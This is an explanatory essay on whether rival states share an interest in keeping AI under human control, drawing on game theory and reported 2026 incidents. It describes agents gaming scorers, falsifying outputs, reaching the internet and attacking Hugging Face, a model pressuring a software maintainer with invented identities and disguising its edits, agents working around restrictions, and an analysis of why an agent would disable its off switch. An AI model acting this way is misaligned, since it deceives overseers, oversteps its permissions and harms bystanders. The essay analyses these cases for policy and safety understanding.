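# Do rival states share an interest in keeping AI under human control, and can it sustain a treaty?

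## What does losing control of AI mean, and why would it matter to a state?

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring them wealth and military strength. Some researchers warn that the competition could end with AI systems that no government, company or person directs, in which case none of the competitors would hold the power. Do the United States and China, the rivals leading AI development, therefore share an interest in keeping AI under human control, and could that interest sustain a treaty?

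A 2025 order by President Donald Trump, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, placed the United States "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he called warnings about the technology a "sick conspiracy" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The slogan holds only if the winner controls the AI it has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with a decisive lead in AI might dominate all other states, but that a sufficiently advanced AI system outside human control might do so instead. A government that loses the race to a rival can still bargain with the rival, spy on it or try to deter it. It is much less clear what a government could do about an AI system that no one controlled.

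### Who loses control, and for how long

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, defines it similarly, as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act uses a looser test, under which the risk begins once people cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

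Because the definitions differ, two governments could both sign a promise to prevent "loss of control" while one had faulty software in mind and the other had human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coding system that wiped an entire working database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers that episode, but the international experts' wording does not, because people easily regained control.

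Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. The researchers call an event a "deviation" if it does limited harm and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, which they equate with the end of humanity. This definition omits the possibility that people might survive but have no way to regain control of their economies or armies, which for a government would be about as final.

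Whether an AI incident is contained or irreversible depends on what people can still do afterwards, and the size of the damage is an imperfect guide to that. Engineers may be able to disconnect a system within hours even if it has blacked out a region, while a system that has copied itself onto machines in dozens of countries may already be beyond recall even if it has harmed nobody yet. The cases recorded so far were contained. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes leading models that have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks", and treats an AI that evades human control altogether as a fear about the future.

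An irreversible loss of control can begin without a dramatic escape. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones. The accidental cases include a society that has depended on AI for so long that its members can no longer collectively decide to switch it off. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology also expects a gradual process. At the top of its severity scale, corrective measures have stopped working.

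It also matters who has lost control. Stix and colleagues found that in defence documents, "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon. If spies steal an AI model, its developer has lost exclusive control of it, but the spies' government has gained a tool. If a model escapes from its developer's computers, the developer has lost control, but humanity has lost control only if nobody else, such as a cloud provider or a government agency, can direct the model or shut it down.

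Rivals have different reasons to care about these cases. A state may gladly steal its competitor's model, and might even welcome a contained accident on the competitor's territory. Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. This seems right for a system that would spread across borders, but less obviously so for smaller accidents. The case for a shared interest is therefore strongest for a loss of control over superintelligence, which governments have never experienced.

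### How capable, and how far from what people intended

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and proposes testing AI systems with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which makes it a poor measure of generality. If a treaty clause took effect "when AGI arrives", states would argue about whether it had. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers believe AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade.

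Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. However, IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and for now keeps the existing legal definition of AI. An American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. In the AI industry, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the term still refers to systems more capable than people at every imaginable skill.

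Loss of control does not strictly require superintelligence. Some of the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected tie the two together, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". How capable the machine must be depends partly on what people have connected it to.

Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise through goal misspecification, when the stated objective or the training reward leaves out something people care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and a misused system may do exactly what its user intends.

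The report names three conditions for a loss of control: the system needs capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment alone is therefore not enough. The propensity can come from misalignment or from a person who instructs the system to escape.

Experts disagree about how likely all three are to occur together. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. One sceptical assessment, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it supports continued monitoring and more research. A government that accepts this assessment has some reason to watch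 the problem, but not necessarily a reason to concede anything to a rival.

### Why nobody can make a great power keep its word

Scholars of international relations use the word *anarchy* for the absence of any government above states. An anarchic system need not be chaotic, and can be peaceful for decades. When a company breaks a contract, the other party can go to a court whose judgments the police will enforce. No comparable authority exists above the United States and China. Each holds a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so the Council cannot order measures against either one without its consent.

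A treaty between great powers therefore has to rest mainly on the parties' own interests. Reputation, allies and domestic law also matter, largely because they change what a government stands to gain or lose by breaking its word. A government that decides the treaty no longer serves its interests can usually leave.

Anarchy also produces the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state that cannot count on anyone for protection arms itself. Its neighbours can't be sure the arms are defensive, so they arm as well, and everybody ends up less safe, even if nobody wanted a fight. AI may make the problem worse than older weapons did because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, outsiders can't count AI capabilities as easily as planes or missiles.

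In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to develop AI more slowly. China's Foreign Ministry complained in reply that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance, CBS News reported. Amodei presented the lead as a means to safety, but it is hard for the Chinese government to distinguish such a lead from a bid for dominance.

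The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would be content to be safe. If one state wants supremacy for its own sake, its rival is right to fear it, and reassurance will not help much.

### Two games

Game theory offers a simple way to check whether an agreement would survive without an enforcer. In the tables below, two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to defect, which means doing what the agreement forbids. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

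The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story in which the police offer each of two suspects leniency for informing on the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

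Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Mutual restraint is not stable here, since either player can go from 3 to 4 by defecting. Outcomes where only one player restrains are not stable either, because that player can go from 1 to 2 by defecting. Only mutual defection is stable, and a promise to restrain doesn't change this because it doesn't change the payoffs.

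The *stag hunt* comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a hare. Some papers call this game a trust dilemma.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now a player who abandons mutual restraint drops from 4 to 3, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who starts to restrain alone drops from 2 to 1. If only one player restrains, either player would gain by switching alone, so no other outcome is stable. Both players do better under mutual restraint than under mutual defection, but which of the two they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

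With these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will restrain is above one half. If restraining alone is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, both players still rank the outcomes in the same order, with mutual restraint first. But A now needs to be more than 87.5% sure that B will restrain, so a government that was 80% sure would defect.

The two games call for different treaties. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will show restraint, so inspection and open communication may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs. For example, a penalty of 2 for defecting against a restrained partner would cut the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. Mutual restraint would then be stable, and the game would become a stag hunt. Because there is no authority above states, the penalty would have to come largely from the other party,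 which could, for instance, resume its own programme.

### Three claims

Arguments about AI treaties often don't distinguish between whether states share an interest in preventing loss of control, whether they recognise that interest, and whether it is strong enough to sustain an agreement. States could share the interest without recognising it, or recognise it and still find it too weak to sustain an agreement.

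Whether states share an interest in keeping AI under human control depends on what losing control would do to them, whatever their leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. If the sceptics are right about the danger, that interest is much weaker. Even a clear shared interest may not be enough to produce restraint. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, but they defect anyway.

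The evidence is mixed on whether governments recognise the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that alarm American researchers. President Xi Jinping spoke publicly in June 2026 of a possible "loss of control". Trump's talk of a conspiracy points the other way, although the Carnegie Endowment scholar Leia Wang told CBS News that the US government does see AI as risky but worries more about competition when dealing with China. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. To cooperate in a stag hunt, each government would have to see the danger and believe that the other saw it too.

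The strength of a government's interest in keeping AI under human control depends on what else it wants and what it fears from its rival. Wang said China's government has rejected calls to slow AI development because it views them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who reasoned that way about AI might race, knowingly accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

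## How could an AI system come to treat people as obstacles?

An AI system could one day work against the people who run it without hating them or being conscious. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's possible position to that of ants living where engineers plan a hydroelectric project. The engineers have nothing against the ants, but flooding the valley to generate electricity would drown them.

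An AI system could come to treat people as obstacles because its developers gave it the wrong goal, or because training produced a goal that nobody had chosen. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, could also overstep its task even if its goal was reasonable. Or a person or a state could deliberately release a harmful agent. These routes overlap. In July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and investigators traced the attack partly to faulty rewards and partly to habits that the agents had picked up in training.

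### The wrong goal

Goal misspecification happens because developers cannot write down everything they care about and instead reward something they can measure. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the system happens to find a shortcut that earns the reward, training makes it more likely to use that shortcut again.

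OpenAI found examples of rewarded shortcuts in the training records of the models behind the July attack. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but was not supposed to see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there, and the scoring program rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. The company also noted that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find unexpected shortcuts, so it is hard to say in advance which ones to punish.

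Greater intelligence does not solve the problem by itself. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a system may understand what its designers meant and still follow the objective they gave it.

### A goal nobody chose

Even with a flawless scoring program, a system can learn the wrong goal, because training rewards what the system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent was still as skilled at the game, but it was pursuing something that had only coincided with the coin during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

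Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. The company had trained its models to work together through an official messaging tool in settings where doing so helped. OpenAI believes the habit then spread to settings without the tool, where agents working on unrelated tasks began leaving notes for one another in shared storage. Some of those exchanges helped the agents score higher, so training reinforced them.

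Testing can catch much of this, but only for situations that resemble the tests. Leading AI systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, and Rendall and colleagues note that they sometimes adjust their behaviour. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for an aircraft engine, which runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

### Accident and misuse

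An agent can do damage even when its goal is roughly right and its task is harmless. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms, as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The police learned of it in October.

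Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October along with several others. In one, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. In two more, models obtained public data without paying the usual fee. The company attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Customers pay for persistence, because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be of little use. Developers have to train it to distinguish obstacles it should try to overcome from restrictions it should respect.

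A criminal group or a state might misuse an agent by giving it a harmful objective and letting it run on machines they do not control. If the agent can copy itself and adapt, they may be unable to recall it, in which case misuse has become loss of control. Something similar has already happened with malware that could not plan or improvise. In June 2017, a program that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's military spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's own state-controlled oil company. OpenAI expects attackers to copy and refine the sort of agent group that escaped from its tests, and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat.

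### Why an agent might prevent interruption

None of the routes so far explains why an AI system would resist people who try to stop it. The usual explanation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other aim. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither is likely to succeed if someone switches it off.

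Suppose an agent counts a completed task as worth 1 and an uncompleted task as worth 0, and gives no weight to anything else. If its operators can interrupt it, it completes the task with probability 0.90. If it first prevents interruption, for instance by disabling the off switch, that probability rises to 0.98. The expected value also rises from 0.90 to 0.98, so the agent disables the switch. It does this without any hostility or desire to survive. The operators matter to it only because their ability to interrupt it lowers its chance of completing the task by 0.08.

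If the agent subtracts a penalty, *c*, whenever it prevents interruption, disabling the switch is worth 0.98 − *c*, which is less than 0.90 when *c* exceeds 0.08. With a penalty of 0.10, for example, the agent gets 0.88 for disabling the switch and 0.90 for leaving it alone, so it does not disable the switch.

This repair is easy for a known task with a known payoff, but the penalty has to apply whether or not anyone is watching. If it applies only when the operators notice, and the agent puts the chance of that at 10%, the expected penalty is 0.1*c*, and *c* has to exceed 0.8. The threshold also rises with the value of the task. If completing the task is worth 10 instead of 1, even a penalty that always applies has to exceed 0.8. Developers would have to set the right penalty for tasks they have not thought of yet.

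The calculation also suggests why good behaviour in a weak system is weak evidence of how a stronger one will behave. Suppose there is no penalty, but the attempt to disable the switch can fail, in which case the operators will notice and end the task for good. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it is worth 0.98*s*, which exceeds 0.90 only when *s* is above about 0.92. An agent with an even chance of success therefore leaves the switch alone and appears cooperative to its operators. If they make it capable enough to pass that threshold without changing its goal, it will disable the switch.

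In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's choices as evidence of it. Such a machine would take an attempted shutdown as a sign that it had misjudged its task, so preventing the shutdown would discard useful information. Developers cannot yet reliably train large models to reason this way.

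Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence and reject the idea that people could simply switch it off. A superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also see a version of the security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain power over them and the AI anticipates that people may shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

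This reasoning is about an agent that pursues one goal consistently, and today's AI models are much less consistent. Whether they behave at all like the agent in the example is an empirical question, and more evidence on it emerged in 2026 than in any earlier year.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible.

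From 8 July, agents found ways onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, and says it was an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research, then spent six days at the company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to help each other, and about 700 went on to join the attack. The investigators missed a small part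 of the activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes.

Much of the harm seems to have come from tasks that no model had ever solved. They made up 22% of the test, according to OpenAI, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had been allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while METR found that they were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

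Mostly, then, the obstacle was a scoring program. Agents tried to alter the records of their own work, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs, though these were all small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

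The agents also showed no obvious instinct for survival. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the rest of the group. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to stay switched on, or with the agent in the worked example, which cares only about its own task. The models had apparently learned something more cooperative and less simple than either theory predicts.

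A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the employees on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July the company took a compromised system offline, and two days later it resumed the tests. It noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July, after the break-in had ended, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. Staff were able to stop the model once they decided to, but for more than three weeks they had not understood that they needed to.

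### A person in the way

In one case from a British test later in July, the obstacle was a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

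In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve any change, so the agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm and shut down all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

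Faulty instructions also contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested the most charitable explanation of the model's behaviour, which is that it thought the whole test was simulated and so saw no reason to spare a maintainer. The researchers recreated the situation in simulation, gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

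When the researchers rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model's mistakes were all cases of taking a real target for a simulated one, never the reverse. In the terms of the worked example, harm to a bystander seems to have carried hardly any penalty. That is more troubling than confusion, which better information would fix.

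Models differ a great deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from a chosen point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against between 0% and 13% for three other models. The agent had already gone far wrong by that point, so the 83% doesn't show how often a fresh agent would start to go wrong. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

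### How much the incidents prove

People found and stopped the agents, so none of these incidents was an irreversible loss of control. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their test environment. In the four cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, Claude models reached outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet.

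Such behaviour also appears to be rare. For the same assessment, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to do harm, which weakens this evidence, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed instance, though those models were older and less capable than Mythos 5.

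Ordinary safeguards also help. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A sceptic can fairly say that the summer's incidents happened because testers removed the safeguards. But companies have to run their most capable models without some safeguards to find out what the models can do, so the least restrained systems will often be the newest ones.

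Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Her suggestion that it might be the last goes beyond the evidence. The incidents show that current agents will sometimes deceive people and break into computers in pursuit of a trivial goal, without anybody telling them to, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent could hold out against people who had noticed it and were determined to stop it.

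### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear this are confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave social animals that urge because it helped them survive and reproduce. They argued that AI systems have no such history and that engineers have no reason to build the urge in.

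Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on an urge, though. Russell replied to LeCun that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun proposes giving machines additional objectives that act as guardrails. In the worked example, this means setting a large penalty, and nobody disputes that a large enough penalty would work. The disagreement is about whether engineers can install one that still works in a system more capable than they are. Evidence from 2026 gives each side some support. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made a very large difference, but Mythos 5 attacked a bystander's project even though it had been through Anthropic's safety training.

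Many of the most alarming scenarios about superintelligence assume an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, at an accelerating pace. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this assumption needs far more support than its proponents have given it. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures, and when one part of a process speeds up, another usually holds it back, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. If Thorstad is right, people would have years to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it.

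Rendall and colleagues consider Thorstad's article one of the strongest on the sceptical side. They reply that the cycle could include hardware and chip production as well as software, and that AI agents' large role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. Agents that write most of a company's code show that AI can contribute to AI research, but an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Even slow progress would leave some dangers, because a society can hand over its decisions gradually and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent.

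James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, raises a more basic objection. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Policy against an undefined threat has no natural limit, because no evidence could count against it.

Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because it is hard to define. But it does not show how probable the danger is, and people have imagined many such threats that never arrived. Perhaps the better response to Fearon is to define something smaller. Researchers can test, without a theory of superintelligence, whether an agent deceives its overseers or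 disables a switch.

High intelligence might not lead an AI system to work out what is morally right and do it, though some people hope it would. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions. Knowing what is right is also different from being moved to do it, as Mythos 5's answers about harming real people and its later attacks illustrate, at least on a small scale.

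### What researchers believe

The most frequently cited survey is now three years old and predates the current kind of AI agents. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Rendall and colleagues report that the researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that 40% of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

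A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's idea. Much of the expert disagreement may therefore come from people who have never encountered the central argument, although those who studied it may have done so because it already worried them.

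Both surveys predate the incidents of July 2026, so they can't show whether those changed anyone's mind. Expertise in building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at forecasting unprecedented events. A government can reasonably conclude from the surveys that many specialists consider the danger serious, but it would be a mistake to treat 10% as a measurement, like the failure rate of a valve.

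### Why borders would offer little protection

In 2026, AI agents went wherever there was something useful to their task. Geo News reports that OpenAI apologised in September because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. The British government's test of an American model ended with pressure on the maintainer of a public software project, which people in any country could have been using. An agent doesn't take national borders into account unless someone has trained it to, and computer networks put few physical barriers in its way.

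Chinese developers face this problem too. According to The Indian Express, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has disclosed unwanted behaviour by its agents, as have the American companies Meta and Google. Developers in both countries train their models by rewarding measurable results, and a faulty reward teaches a model to take shortcuts wherever it is trained.

A far more capable system might exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends copies of itself, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments and promises to help them dominate the world. Gloor supposes it would choose governments with little to lose. A country that kept its own AI under tight control could then face an AI that its rival built and a third state agreed to run.

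The state that built the system would probably be in danger first, because its officials and engineers would be closest to the switch. But the reasoning in the worked example also applies to other states. Suppose the agent has already disabled its operators' switch and raised its chance of success to 0.98, and that half of the remaining risk comes from a foreign government able to cut off some of the machines it runs on. Removing that government's ability to interfere would raise the chance to 0.99. An agent that values only completing its task would do so, whichever government it was.

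## Does a government that seeks power have reason to keep AI under human control?

A government that cares only about itself still has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. If that is right, the fear could motivate even governments that ignore every appeal to the common good, which are the ones a treaty between rivals would need most.

The argument has four premises:

1. A government has power over others only as far as it has instruments that do what it wants, such as soldiers, officials, weapons and software.
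2. An AI system outside human control does not do what the government wants, and a capable enough system may compete with the government for power.
3. The harm from such a system would fall on the state that built it as well as on other states.
4. The government wants to survive and to keep or extend its power.

The government therefore has a reason to prevent a loss of control over AI, whether in its own laboratories or in a rival's. Other reasons may outweigh this one. A government could accept this argument and still lie to its rival, spy on it and hope to dominate it.

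The argument from self-interest also doesn't require governments to agree about values. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) compares a runaway AI to an alien invasion, against which governments might set aside their feuds. She would leave human rights and constitutional principles out of the founding agreement so that states that disagree about them could still sign. She concedes that even this minimal goal assumes that human life and civilisation have value in themselves. The argument from self-interest assumes less, because a dictator who placed no value on human life in general would still want to stay alive and have subjects.

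### Power without obedience

A government can gain some kinds of power by using things it cannot control. In June 1938 the Chinese Nationalist government breached the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese army. Nobody could control the flood, and it killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians, but it did delay the Japanese. A desperate government might similarly release an AI agent it could not control into an enemy's networks.

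A government that gives up control of its AI gains only the power to destroy. To govern a territory or deter a rival, it must be able to threaten and then relent, so it needs instruments that stop when told to. Unlike a deliberately released flood, a capable AI agent might also have reason to disable anyone who could interrupt its task, starting with its operators.

The argument holds even if no AI ever tries to rule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. An AI that crippled a country's tax system and power grid while pursuing some trivial aim would weaken the government.

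### Survival first

Realists expect less from the good intentions of states than other schools of international relations do. They think that states with no authority above them put their own survival first. Defensive realists expect most states to settle for enough power to be safe, while offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer expect great powers to take as much as they can get, because they can never be sure how much is enough. The argument from self-interest works on either view, since a state must survive to have any power.

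In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use defensive realism to argue against those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every rival. If so, a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control would have the same advantage over the owner. The greater a government expects this advantage to be, the more danger it should see in losing control of the system. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

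This is a good reply to anyone who says that superintelligence will be powerful enough to dominate the world but not powerful enough to be dangerous. It is less effective against someone who thinks control will be easy. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a government that put the chance at one in a million could accept their reasoning and race anyway.

The political scientist Nathan Sears went further from the same starting point. He argued that realism should predict that states will eliminate threats to humanity, because no state can outlive it. He thought their failure to do so exposed a problem in the theory. Katzke and Futerman disagree, and give an example. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that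 China will develop superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the US government considers those two outcomes equally bad and cares only about national survival, it will build, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%. Its decision exposes everyone else to the 10% risk.

The example depends heavily on two of its assumptions. The first is that domination by China would be as bad as extinction. Germany and Japan recovered from total defeat and occupation after 1945, but no nation could recover from extinction. The second is that the 20% is fixed. If an agreement could bring it below 10%, the same government would hold back, even if it were just as selfish. It has an interest in keeping control of AI in both cases, but at 20% a bigger fear outweighs that interest.

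### A harm the builder shares

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, mainly harms the country it hits. The paper assumes that states care only about matters such as their own survival, prosperity and position, and still finds conditions under which a state would choose to pause.

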